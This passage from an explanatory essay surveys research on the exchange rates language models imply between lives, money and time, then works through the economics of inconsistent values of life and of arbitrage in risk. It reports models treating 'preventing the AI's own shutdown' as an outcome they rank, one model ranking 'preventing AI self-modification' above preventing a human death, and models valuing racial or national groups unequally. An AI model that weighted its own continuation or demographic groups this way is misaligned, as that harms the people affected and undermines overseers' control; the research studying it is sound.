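A blogger later applied a similar method to newer models. GPT-5's answers implied nearly equal values for most racial groups but a value for white lives about one-twentieth as high, while Grok 4 Fast's answers implied roughly equal values across the groups. Readers objected that the wording problem applied here too. One pointed out that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of its list of immigration categories and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, though the two phrases describe the same people. The tone of the label explains this difference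 better than a fixed valuation of the people does.

### One model in five contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the task, rather than the label, can also shift a model's exchange rates. It gave five models the same choices in five deployment contexts. The models were two versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The fifth was neutral and contained only the question.

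The researchers put one line before the question to set the task and another after it to tell the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens (fragments of words) before it chose. They also ran the experiment without reasoning and found the same general patterns.

The 50 outcomes included preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing sums of money, saving animals, and preventing the AI's own shutdown. Each model chose between every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities much as Mazeika's team had, and set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context so they could compare the results.

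The broad ordering hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In every context, models tended to rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it.

The exchange rates were much less stable. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts and compared the largest result with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. At that ratio, preventing a death might be worth two of some other outcome in one context and about five in another.

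| Model | Median shift in exchange rates | Shift at the 90th percentile | Outcomes that changed rank significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 times | 21 times | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 times | 5 times | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 times | 22 times | 70% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 times | 37 times | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 times | 25 times | 70% |

The smallest model shifted least and Claude shifted most. Mazeika's team found that larger models are more coherent within a single context. But a model can have almost no cycles in its preferences within each context and still use quite different rates from one context to the next.

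Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest exaggerates the usual difference. The rates differed by a factor of about 1.55 between a typical pair of contexts. Some of the spread must also be sampling noise. In addition, the ratios become unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the huge shifts at the 90th percentile.

But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a companion experiment, the same models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had the more interesting culture. For the larger Llama model, changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5%.

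The rate between money and human life varied across contexts by a median factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues take this to mean that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, which is true if utility rises in proportion to money. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, as in Mazeika's curves for other goods, the dollar amounts could vary far more. Suppose that $1 has a utility of zero and a life is worth $1 million in one context. Multiplying the life's utility by 1.89 would raise its equivalent to over $200 billion. The factor of 1.89 is therefore good evidence that the rate is unstable, but it may not indicate how much money a model would spend.

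Some models even ranked lives against each other differently depending on the context. Qwen's rankings of the human-life outcomes had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most, compared with 0.96 for Claude. Claude's rankings of money were less stable than its rankings of lives, especially in the Reddit context, where it ranked debts higher. When writing a school essay, Claude also ranked "preventing AI self-modification" above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

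Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A model writing a Reddit post may reasonably choose what a Reddit user would choose. That would explain the difference without making the model incoherent in the sense used here, but it would still be a problem for anyone who uses a value measured in one task as a guide to another.

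That problem arises whenever one model is used in many sectors. An insurer might use the same model to assess claims, schedule building repairs and draft safety policies. All three uses involve risks of death, and each could have its own implicit value of life. Testing the model once with a bare question wouldn't reveal those values, since the neutral context was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit. If the money-for-life rate does nearly double between contexts, the values implied by one model vary more than those American agencies now use.

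None of the four tasks in the study was medical, legal or military, so the size of the shift between, say, a hospital and a repair schedule is unknown. An operator would have to measure it using the instructions and documents that the model receives in actual use.

### Choosing between life stories

A model's answers also depend on whose values it is supposed to express. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would, and compared its choices with those of 2,907 Americans. Each choice was between two completed lives, described in a few paragraphs that covered work, family, income and death. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

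The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as household income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. Because these details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much income people would trade for a longer life. Unlike the surveys behind some official values, this method doesn't ask anyone to think about tiny probabilities. But it also differs from a VSL, which concerns a small change in risk rather than the length of a whole life.

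Two Americans who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random American about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. People made the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later, so a more consistent respondent with typical tastes can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that the model matched the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

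Reasoning moved GPT-5.4's trade-off between income and longevity further from the one people made. The published coefficients imply that, when it answered immediately, the model put about 45% more weight on longevity relative to income than people did, and about 127% more when it reasoned. If a typical respondent would give up 1% of income for a 1% longer life, the model would give up about 1.5% without reasoning and 2.3% with it. The 45% gap could be due to chance, but the 127% gap was too large for that. So reasoning can make a model value the lives of different nationalities more equally, as Mazeika reported, and also move its trade-off between income and longevity away from what people choose.

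The human results were unpublished when the researchers tested the model, so it couldn't have copied them. It evidently learned a good deal from other writing about how Americans value their lives. Its estimates didn't improve when the researchers described each respondent's age, family and attitudes. A model that can estimate people's values when asked also won't necessarily apply them when it is doing another task.

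### Prices for time and discomfort

Several studies have measured the monetary value models place on a user's time. In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Antwerp told six models that they were assistants making decisions for a user, then had them accept or decline offers such as a refund for waiting an extra hour. The study defined the price of the delay as the refund at which a model accepted the offer half the time.

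The price that models put on an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 55-fold difference. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, Llama 3.3 accepted about €1, GPT-4o required almost €150, and Mixtral refused even €1,000. Some models also rejected €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and when the researchers asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious.

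Small changes in wording also shifted these prices. When the user asked in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese the model refused offers of up to €1,000.

Whenever a system accepts danger to save time, the value it places on an hour affects the value it implies for a life. Suppose a system accepts a 1 in 10 million risk of a death to save an hour. Under the earlier formula for driving, it values a life at €2 million if the hour is worth €0.20, and at about €111 million if the hour is worth €11.09. Two assistants could therefore accept the same risks but imply very different values of life. These figures are only calculations, since Cedro and colleagues tested decisions about appointments and food deliveries, and none about safety.

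*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, varied the user's country. Five newer models priced an hour's delay for users in 193 countries, with offers between $1 and $25. The average price was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, priced the hour at $6.30 for European users and $1.10 for African users, close to the $1 minimum. For two of the five models, a country's average income explained over 80% of the variation in price between countries.

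GPT-4o's exchange rates for lives favored poorer countries, whereas these prices for time mostly favored richer ones. The two results come from different models, so they don't prove that any single model is inconsistent, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model will favor the same countries in every kind of trade-off. A lower price for time may also be sensible where wages are lower, since the user would earn less in the lost hour. He and colleagues avoid saying which pattern would be fair. They also found that the prices were sensitive to phrasing. Under one of three wordings, Mistral Large 3 gave all 193 countries the maximum of $25.

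Researchers can also infer the prices a model places on things from its choices, without asking for them directly. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, then calculated what each feature was worth to the model. This is closer to how one would study a deployed system, because the values come from complete decisions. The larger models generally placed higher prices on features than human guests in an earlier study had, although information about the user could raise or lower these prices. The method failed with several smaller models, because some mostly chose whichever room came first and others appeared to prefer higher prices.

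### Stated preferences and behavior

All of these experiments record what a model picks when given a choice. Mazeika's team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to another form of question, but the wording made it obvious that the scenario was hypothetical.

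Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would act on such preferences. They first fitted rankings for seven models, including how each ranked saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions. These rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked each model to write a competition entry and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

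The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The test could detect changes in effort, because models wrote the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons when told how important it was to do well. The models also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

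This is good evidence that the models don't work harder to save the nationalities they favor in forced choices. It is weaker evidence about systems that decide who gets help. A model could work equally hard for everyone and still rank people unfairly when asked to, and an AI that sorts patients has to rank them. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

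*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to a model's answers to predict its choices in the last round of games with payoffs, when it has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model earned for itself. These games involved no lives, but the result is another reason not to treat fitted preferences as forecasts of behavior.

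One critic of *Utility Engineering* suggested a more direct test. Researchers could give a model a simulated job, such as advising on a military conflict, comparing charities or running a company whose work carries some risk of death, and vary only the nationality of the people affected. To test a system that sorts patients, they would submit the same medical records under different nationalities and measure how sick patients of each nationality have to be before the system recommends treatment.

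## When inconsistent values cost lives

A gap between two values of life is harmful only if it leads to deaths that the same money could have prevented. The best-known argument that this happens involves a hospital administrator with a fixed budget.

### The hospital administrator

In an experiment from 2000, psychologists told people about Robert, an administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as better equipment. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that better equipment presumably saves lives too. He imagines Robert with a budget of $100 million and several ways to spend it. Johnny's $1 million transplant would save one life, a $100,000 dialysis machine would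 save three, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save an expected 100.

Yudkowsky supposes that Robert wants only to save as many people as possible and doesn't care about money. If Robert succeeds, his choices will look as though he had put a single price on a life. He might, for example, have taken every option that cost less than $500,000 per life and refused every option that cost more. If no single price fits his choices, he has paid more to save one person than it would have cost to save someone else, and he could save more people by moving the money. For instance, he might pay $1 million for Johnny's transplant but turn down ten dialysis machines that would save 30 people for the same amount.

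Robert's choices can imply a price per life even if he has no number in mind. If he takes every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and has none in between, his choices fit any price between those two figures. Like a health service's spending limit, the price depends on his budget and his options, not his opinion of what a life is worth, and it would rise if his budget did.

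### Deriving the price

The same result follows from a short calculation. Let *xᵢ* be the amount Robert spends on program *i*, *Lᵢ(xᵢ)* the number of lives the program then saves, and *B* his budget. He wants to

maximize L₁(x₁) + L₂(x₂) + … + Lₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B

Assume that he can spend any amount on each program and that each extra dollar saves slightly less than the one before. The slope *Lᵢ′(xᵢ)* is the number of lives (a tiny fraction of one) that the next dollar would save. If this number is higher for nurses than for ambulances, Robert should move a dollar from ambulances to nurses, and keep doing so until the two are equal. At the best allocation, every program that receives money therefore has the same slope, λ:

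L₁′(x₁) = L₂′(x₂) = … = λ

Since λ is in lives per dollar, 1/λ is in dollars per life. It is the cost of the last life saved, or the shadow price. The textbook *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the general rule that λ is the rate at which the best possible result improves as the limit on a resource rises. (Economists often use "shadow price" for λ itself, which is the price of a dollar in lives.)

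Suppose that with *x* million dollars, a nursing program saves 20√x lives and an ambulance program saves 10√x. An extra $1 million then saves about 10/√x more lives in nursing and 5/√x more in ambulances, and these rates are equal when nursing gets four times as much money. With a budget of $125 million, nursing should get $100 million and ambulances $25 million. The two programs then save 200 and 50 people, and another $1 million would save about one more in either, so the shadow price is $1 million per life. Splitting the budget equally would save about 237 people instead of 250, and the last life saved would cost about $790,000 in nursing and $1.6 million in ambulances.

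### Options that are too big to split

Real options often come in fixed sizes. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) gives an example of an agency with 70 units of a resource and five possible projects. In the table, the units stand for millions of dollars and the benefits stand for lives.

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
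| A | $10 million | 40 | $250,000 |
| B | $40 million | 100 | $400,000 |
| C | $30 million | 60 | $500,000 |
| D | $20 million | 20 | $1 million |
| E | $40 million | 30 | $1.3 million |

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the agency can carry out part of a project. The agency funds A and B in full and spends its last $20 million on two-thirds of C. This plan saves 180 people in total, at a shadow price of $500,000.

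If the agency can't fund part of a project, it can save at most 160 people, in two ways. It can fund B and C, refusing A at $250,000 per life while paying $500,000 per life for C. Or it can fund A, B and D, refusing C at $500,000 per life while paying $1 million per life for D. No single limit on cost per life would produce either set of choices, yet both save as many people as possible. An auditor who saw only the costs per life would wrongly conclude that the agency was incoherent.

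*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed that any solution found by searching for a single price is the best one, but the search doesn't always find one. For all-or-nothing projects, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that the search finds the best set only if that set is a corner point of the problem in which projects can be split. With $80 million, for instance, the agency could fund exactly A, B and C, and a single price would fit again.

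This caveat matters most when a budget covers only a few large purchases. Yudkowsky mentions an option that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, which is only $2,000 per life but twice Robert's budget. An AI system that makes thousands of small decisions usually has more room to adjust. For example, a hospital can lower an alarm's threshold slightly and pay for a few more nurse visits. A large, lasting gap between two such systems is therefore harder to attribute to the size of the options.

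### Two AI systems with one owner

Suppose a city owns two AI systems. One monitors elderly residents at home and sends a nurse when the visit would cost no more than $500,000 per expected life saved. The other schedules bridge repairs and approves them at up to $10 million per life. If the city moved $10 million from the least effective approved repairs to the nurse visits that just missed the cutoff, about one more person would die on bridges, but the visits would save about 20 people, a net gain of about 19 lives.

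The gain shrinks as the city moves more money, because it runs out of cheap nurse visits and starts to give up repairs that are more valuable. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Money moved | Lives lost on bridges | Lives saved by nurses | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 1 | 20 | +19 |
| Second $10 million | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Third $10 million | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Fourth $10 million | 5 | 4 | −1 |

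The city should move $30 million and no more. This would save 28 more people for the same total spending, and both systems would then have a limit between $2 million and $2.5 million per life. Over two-thirds of the gain comes from the first $10 million, so a 20-fold gap between two limits is a poor guide to how many lives are at stake overall, which depends on how many options lie between the limits. Tengs and Graham compiled this kind of list for 185 measures and estimated that 60,000 more deaths a year could be prevented.

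Besides changing the limits, the city must move money from bridges to alarms. If it lowered the bridge limit to $500,000 and used the savings to cut taxes, both systems would have the same limit, but at least 12 more people would die. Raising the alarm limit to $10 million would save lives, but the city might not be able to afford it.

### What the argument assumes about the owner

The calculation assumes that the two systems serve the same aim, that every life counts equally, that money can move between them, and that they have no benefits apart from saving lives.

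A firm or city that owns both systems usually satisfies the first assumption, since it has to answer for both. *What were you thinking?* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) describes coherence as a test for people who decide on behalf of others. Investors may ask a fund manager what beliefs underlie her valuations, and citizens may ask whether a government's rules and regulations are coherent as a whole. The decision-maker passes if one account can justify all the decisions together.

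The argument also holds for an owner who cares about money as well as lives. Suppose a company is willing to pay up to $3 million to prevent a death by any of its systems. If one system spends up to $500,000 per death prevented and another spends up to $10 million, the company can cut $10 million from the second, spend $500,000 of it on the first, and prevent as many deaths as before with $9.5 million left over.

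Uncertainty about the risks could explain some gaps. Gilboa and Samuelson allow a decision-maker to consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the probability least favorable to it. The city's engineers might estimate that a repair costs $10 million per life saved, but not be able to rule out a risk of collapse 20 times as high. At the higher risk, the repair costs $500,000 per life saved, the same as the alarm's limit. This is a good defense only if the city is equally cautious about the risks the alarm covers.

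A firm can usually move money between its own systems, and a government can do the same with money it spends directly. But when a government withdraws a regulation, the savings stay with the people who no longer have to comply. Two government AI systems could therefore have very different limits, and no official would be able to move money from one to the other.

Whether the assumption about other benefits holds depends on what the systems do, not on who owns them. The bridge repairs may justify a higher cost per life because they also prevent delays, just as the road scheme also shortens journeys. Avoided delays worth $9.5 million for each life saved would justify the whole gap.

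The argument still holds, in modified form, when some lives are given more weight than others. Yudkowsky's administrator might value one 10-year-old as much as five 70-year-olds. He would then move $100,000 from saving eight older people to saving two children. He would save six fewer people but get more of what he wants, since he values two children as much as ten older people. He would have to equalize the weighted number of lives saved by the last dollar spent on each group. To defend its 20-fold gap this way, the city would have to value a bridge user's life 20 times as much as an elderly resident's.

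The weights given to different lives have to stay the same from one decision to the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone who trades apples and oranges at shifting rates, and the same numbers can be applied to lives. Suppose an administrator gives up eight older people to save two children, then gives up one of those children to save two older people and the other to save three. He ends up saving three fewer older people and no more children than if he had made no trades, which is worse whatever a child's life is worth compared with an older person's. A hospital that used one language model for several tasks could make the same mistake if the model's exchange rate between age groups shifted between tasks.

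### Systems with different owners

Now suppose that a charity runs the alarm and a private toll company runs the bridges. The charity will spend up to $500,000 to save a life, and the company will spend up to $10 million. Each applies its limit consistently, so neither can save more people by rearranging its own spending. Moving $10 million from the company to the charity would still save 19 more people overall, but nobody has the authority to move it, and the company may care more about its customers than about the charity's patients.

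This outcome is dominated if the aims are to save as many people as possible and to spend as little as possible in total, but not if one of the aims is to protect the company's customers, because one more of them would die under the alternative. Weinstein and Zeckhauser analyze a similar problem, in which two people must divide goods they value differently. Each value of λ gives a different efficient division, and a higher λ favors the second person. Similarly, a division of safety money that looks wasteful when all lives count equally could be efficient for someone who gives one group 20 times the weight of another.

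When two actors value lives differently, both can do worse by aims they share. Suppose two aid agencies want to save both children and adults, whoever does the saving. The first treats one child as equal to five adults, and the second treats one child as equal to two. Each has adjusted its programs to match, so saving one more child would mean saving five fewer adults at the first agency and two fewer at the second. If the first saves one fewer child and five more adults, and the second saves one more child and two fewer adults, three more adults survive and the number of children saved stays the same. Both agencies prefer this result, although each was already acting consistently with its own values.

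Neither agency could have found this improvement by auditing itself. If AI systems made the allocations, testing each one for consistency would find nothing wrong, because the loss shows up only when someone compares their exchange rates. The agencies don't need to pay each other in this example, but they do need to know about the difference and trust each other to make the change. (Differences like this may also let someone trade for profit, which is a separate question.)

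### Thornley's objection

Yudkowsky presents the hospital example as one of many "coherence theorems", which he uses to explain why people model rational agents, including advanced AI, as maximizing *expected utility*. That means giving each outcome a score, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents who don't do this risk choosing dominated strategies. The most cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and doesn't involve dominated strategies.

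Thornley focuses on the axiom of *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. An agent that does neither has a gap in its preferences. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg.

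A gap in an AI system's rankings can apparently lead to needless deaths. Suppose a system can't rank saving 40 children against saving either 100 adults or 99 adults. It might switch from the 100 adults to the children, then from the children to the 99 adults, and so save one fewer adult with no gain. Thornley replies that the system can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the chance to save 100 adults, it would refuse to switch to saving 99. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes this reply with a rule for choosing between whole plans, and gives conditions under which an agent with gaps can avoid foreseeable losses.

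The objection succeeds against the general claim about AI, because these theorems don't imply that a sufficiently capable system will settle on one price for a life, or even be able to compare every pair of lives. But the hospital result doesn't depend on that claim. It starts with a stated aim, a budget and a list of options, and shows by arithmetic that some allocations save fewer people than others. If the city pays $10 million to save one person when it could save 20 for the same money, it saves 19 fewer people, however its software represents preferences.

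Thornley's remedy also requires the system to keep a record of the options it has turned down. Suppose one system switches from the 100 adults to the children, and another later switches from the children to the 99 adults. Each has followed the rule according to its own records, but together they have lost one adult. An owner who relies on this remedy would need to give the systems a shared record.

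*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* supports the point that inconsistent choices can defeat an agent's own aim even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Its proof involves no trades or adversaries, so it avoids a common objection to coherence arguments, that nobody is offering AI systems a series of bad trades. The theorem considers an agent that faces no uncertainty and cares only about final outcomes. If the agent sometimes chooses outcome X when it could have had Y, and sometimes Y when it could have had X, its choices can be optimal only if X and Y are equally good. Real safety decisions involve uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

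### When fixing two values makes things worse

Bringing two values into line isn't always an improvement if others stay wrong. The economists Lipsey and Lancaster showed this in a 1956 theorem called the *theory of second best*. Wiens (2019) explains in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that if something prevents one part of an economy from being efficient, making the other parts efficient won't necessarily give the best result available. Wiens adds that the mathematics applies to optimization in general, not just to economics.

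Suppose the city has a third AI system, which plans flood defenses and approves projects that cost up to $50 million per life saved. The city lowers the bridge limit from $10 million to $500,000 to match the alarm, and its budget rules require it to spend the savings on flood defenses. According to the earlier table, saving the first $40 million on bridges leads to 12 more deaths. Spending that $40 million on flood defenses prevents less than one death, because every project the system hasn't already approved costs more than $50 million per life saved. The change makes two of the three systems use the same value per life, but at least 11 more people die overall.

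People's behavior can have a similar effect. Suppose a country spends up to $10 million per life saved on air safety, $2 million on rail and $500,000 on roads, then raises the rail limit to $10 million to match air. The new rail equipment costs $50 million and prevents eight train deaths a year. But fares rise, and passengers shift 2 billion passenger-miles a year from trains to cars. If cars kill seven people per billion passenger-miles and trains kill one, the shift causes 12 more deaths a year, a net increase of four. If the country had first cut road deaths to two per billion passenger-miles, the shift would cause only two more deaths, and the rail improvements would save a net six lives a year.

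*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an economic example with three equally important goods. If one good has a 10% tax that nobody can remove, the best tax on another is 4.6%, and abolishing any tax of up to 9.6% on that second good makes people worse off. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing a tax of up to 61% on the second good makes them worse off. In the transport example, the best limit for rail may likewise be below the limit for air as long as roads remain dangerous.

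Wiens stresses that only certain kinds of constraint cause this problem. The danger arises when money or people move into the part that is still wrong. If the flood system's budget is fixed and its work doesn't affect bridges or nurse visits, moving $10 million from bridges to nurses still saves 19 people, even if the city spends its flood money badly.

Officials often don't know whether that will happen. The economist Ng argued that in this situation they should follow the usual rules for efficiency. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions favor leaving things as they are, and that under more realistic assumptions there is no general presumption for any policy, including doing nothing. So before the city changes either limit, it should find out which budget will receive the savings and whether residents will respond in ways that put them at greater risk.

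## Who could profit from the differences

A gap between two values of life can lead to deaths even if nobody exploits it, as when a city spends too much on bridges and too little on nurse visits. It may also let someone make money through a money pump or arbitrage. Arbitrage is the more realistic worry because it requires only two parties with different prices, while a money pump works only on an agent with circular preferences.

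### A money pump and a pair of bets

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title outweighs an extra $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the better title. The academic starts with A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

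An academic who knew about all three offers could avoid this by stopping at C, because they would see that accepting B leads back to A at a cost. Gustafsson answers with a version in which foresight doesn't help. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a fee. If they refuse, the dean will offer B, and if they refuse that too, they can choose between A and C. The academic knows they would take C at the last step, so they would take B at the step before. Since they prefer A to B, even after paying a small fee, they pay at the start to keep a contract they already had.

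Language models seem to offer few openings of this kind, since the largest ones that Mazeika's team tested rarely had circular preferences.

Arbitrage is possible even when nobody is confused. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) discusses philosopher David Christensen's argument about a bookmaker who bets with two people at once. Suppose a husband thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 50% and his wife thinks it is 70%. The bookmaker buys a ticket from the husband for $50 that pays $100 if it rains, and sells an identical ticket to the wife for $70. If it rains, the bookmaker collects $100 from the husband and pays it to the wife. If it stays dry, nobody owes anything. The bookmaker keeps the $20 difference either way.

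Both spouses traded at prices they considered fair, and Christensen holds that such a disagreement needn't make either of them irrational. But if they share a bank account, their household has lost $20 for certain.

### Moving one expected death

The same thing can happen with risks of death. Suppose two companies use AI systems to decide which hazardous loads their trucks carry, and each load has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone along its route. System A will pay up to $14 million to avoid one expected death, so it will pay up to $14,000 to get rid of a load. System B will accept one expected death for $2 million, so it will take a load for $2,000. A broker signs contracts with both companies and moves 1,000 loads from A to B.

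| | Change in money | Change in expected deaths along its routes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | −$14 million | −1 |
| Broker | +$12 million | none |
| Company B | +$2 million | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The broker gains up to $12 million without preventing any deaths. In practice, the broker would have to leave each company a little better off, or the two could deal directly and split the gain. Both systems have done well by their own standards, since neither paid more or accepted less than its limit. The people who live along company B's routes lose, because they now face the risk that company A's neighbors used to face and receive nothing unless company B passes on some of its $2 million.

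The trade can go ahead even if it kills more people. Suppose company B's trucks are older, so the same 1,000 loads would cause three expected deaths instead of one. System B would ask for $6 million and the broker would still make up to $8 million, although two more people would die on average. If *V* is a system's value per life and *d* is the number of expected deaths on its side, the trade is profitable whenever

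V(A) × d(A) > V(B) × d(B)

With these values, moving one expected death from A stays profitable until it causes seven at B.

If one company owns both systems, it pays the broker $14 million through system A and gets $2 million back through system B. It has lost $12 million and still has one expected death on its routes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a similar example, in which a diner with circular tastes pays a penny to swap one slice of pizza for another and, after two more swaps, gets back the original slice.

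Unlike the diner's loss, the company's is limited. System A would charge $14 million to take the loads back, so the broker can't repeat the trade with the same loads and has to wait for new ones. If A had paid B directly, the money would have stayed in the company, so an owner of several systems loses money in this way only when an outsider trades with more than one of them.

### When a gap can be exploited

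The broker's profit depends on four conditions:

- Someone can move the risk, at a cost smaller than the gap between the two values.
- Someone deals with both systems, directly or through intermediaries.
- That person knows the two values or can discover them.
- No law forbids the move, or nobody enforces the law that does.

Many of the largest gaps may waste lives, but a broker can't profit from them because the risks can't be moved from one sector to another. A hospital can't transfer a patient's chance of heart failure to a bridge. British departments value a QALY at two or more times what NICE will normally pay for one, but a trader can't move a patient's illness from the health service to the transport ministry.

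Industrial hazards are easier to move. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, examines what happened after the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter in January 2009, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Most of the American plants affected recycled car batteries, and making 14 of them comply would have cost about $9.6 million a year in total. By the end of 2014, exports of used batteries to Mexico had quadrupled.

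Lead levels near the affected American plants fell by about 44%. In Mexico, the share of babies with low birth weight within two miles of the recycling plants rose by an estimated 2 percentage points from 9.5%, compared with areas slightly farther away. Among mothers at health ministry hospitals, who tend to be poorer, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%. The researchers found no significant effect among mothers at other hospitals.

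Trade law helped determine where the risk went. Most countries have ratified a convention on hazardous waste, but the United States hasn't. In principle, the convention bars those countries from trading hazardous waste with the United States unless they have a separate agreement, and only Canada and Mexico had one.

This is strong evidence that a hazard moved to where the rules were looser, but weaker evidence about the value countries place on life. The study measured birth weights, not deaths, and a country may keep an old limit for many reasons besides placing a low value on its citizens' lives. The effect may also be unusual, since Tanaka and colleagues note that earlier studies found little direct evidence of polluting industries moving from rich countries to poor ones.

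American battery makers have also bought recycled lead from Nigeria, where workers and residents bear a risk that makes batteries cheaper for drivers elsewhere. *Recycling lead for U.S. car batteries is poisoning people* (The Examination, 2025) describes blood tests that reporters arranged for 70 volunteers who lived near or worked in factories around the town of Ogijo. Seven in ten had harmful levels of lead, including every worker. Volunteers may not be typical of the town, but soil at one school contained about 20 times as much lead as soil at a preschool near a notorious recycling plant in California.

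Competition among Nigerian battery recyclers favored the companies that spent least on protecting people. The manager of one recycler, Green Recycling, called the business "a bad investment unless you're dirty." The company had installed much cleaner equipment, and to cover the cost it had to offer less for dead batteries than its competitors did. It couldn't get enough batteries and closed in 2025.

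The buyers didn't need to know what value anyone put on a Nigerian life, because the price of lead already included the saving on safety. They bought through trading companies such as Trafigura, which told the reporters that it follows all regulations and drops suppliers that consistently fail to improve. East Penn, the second-largest American maker of car batteries, said it had paid little attention to where its lead came from. It stopped buying Nigerian lead after the reporters asked. Others in the industry had been told of the danger, but a proposal to certify clean factories "went nowhere," according to The Examination's *The auto industry was warned*.

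The factories were breaking existing Nigerian laws, but enforcement was weak. Officials closed five smelters in September 2025 and let them reopen within days. By December they had again shut down recycling factories in the area, as The Examination's *Nigeria closes factories linked to U.S. auto industry amid lead poisoning inquiry* (2025) reports. If the closures last, they will end this opportunity, though buyers could look for lead in another country.

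A company can also move a risk between jurisdictions on its own. In December 2016, California revoked the registration of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Two days later, Uber moved a fleet of its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016). Both states' rules were public, and no law stopped Uber from leaving California.

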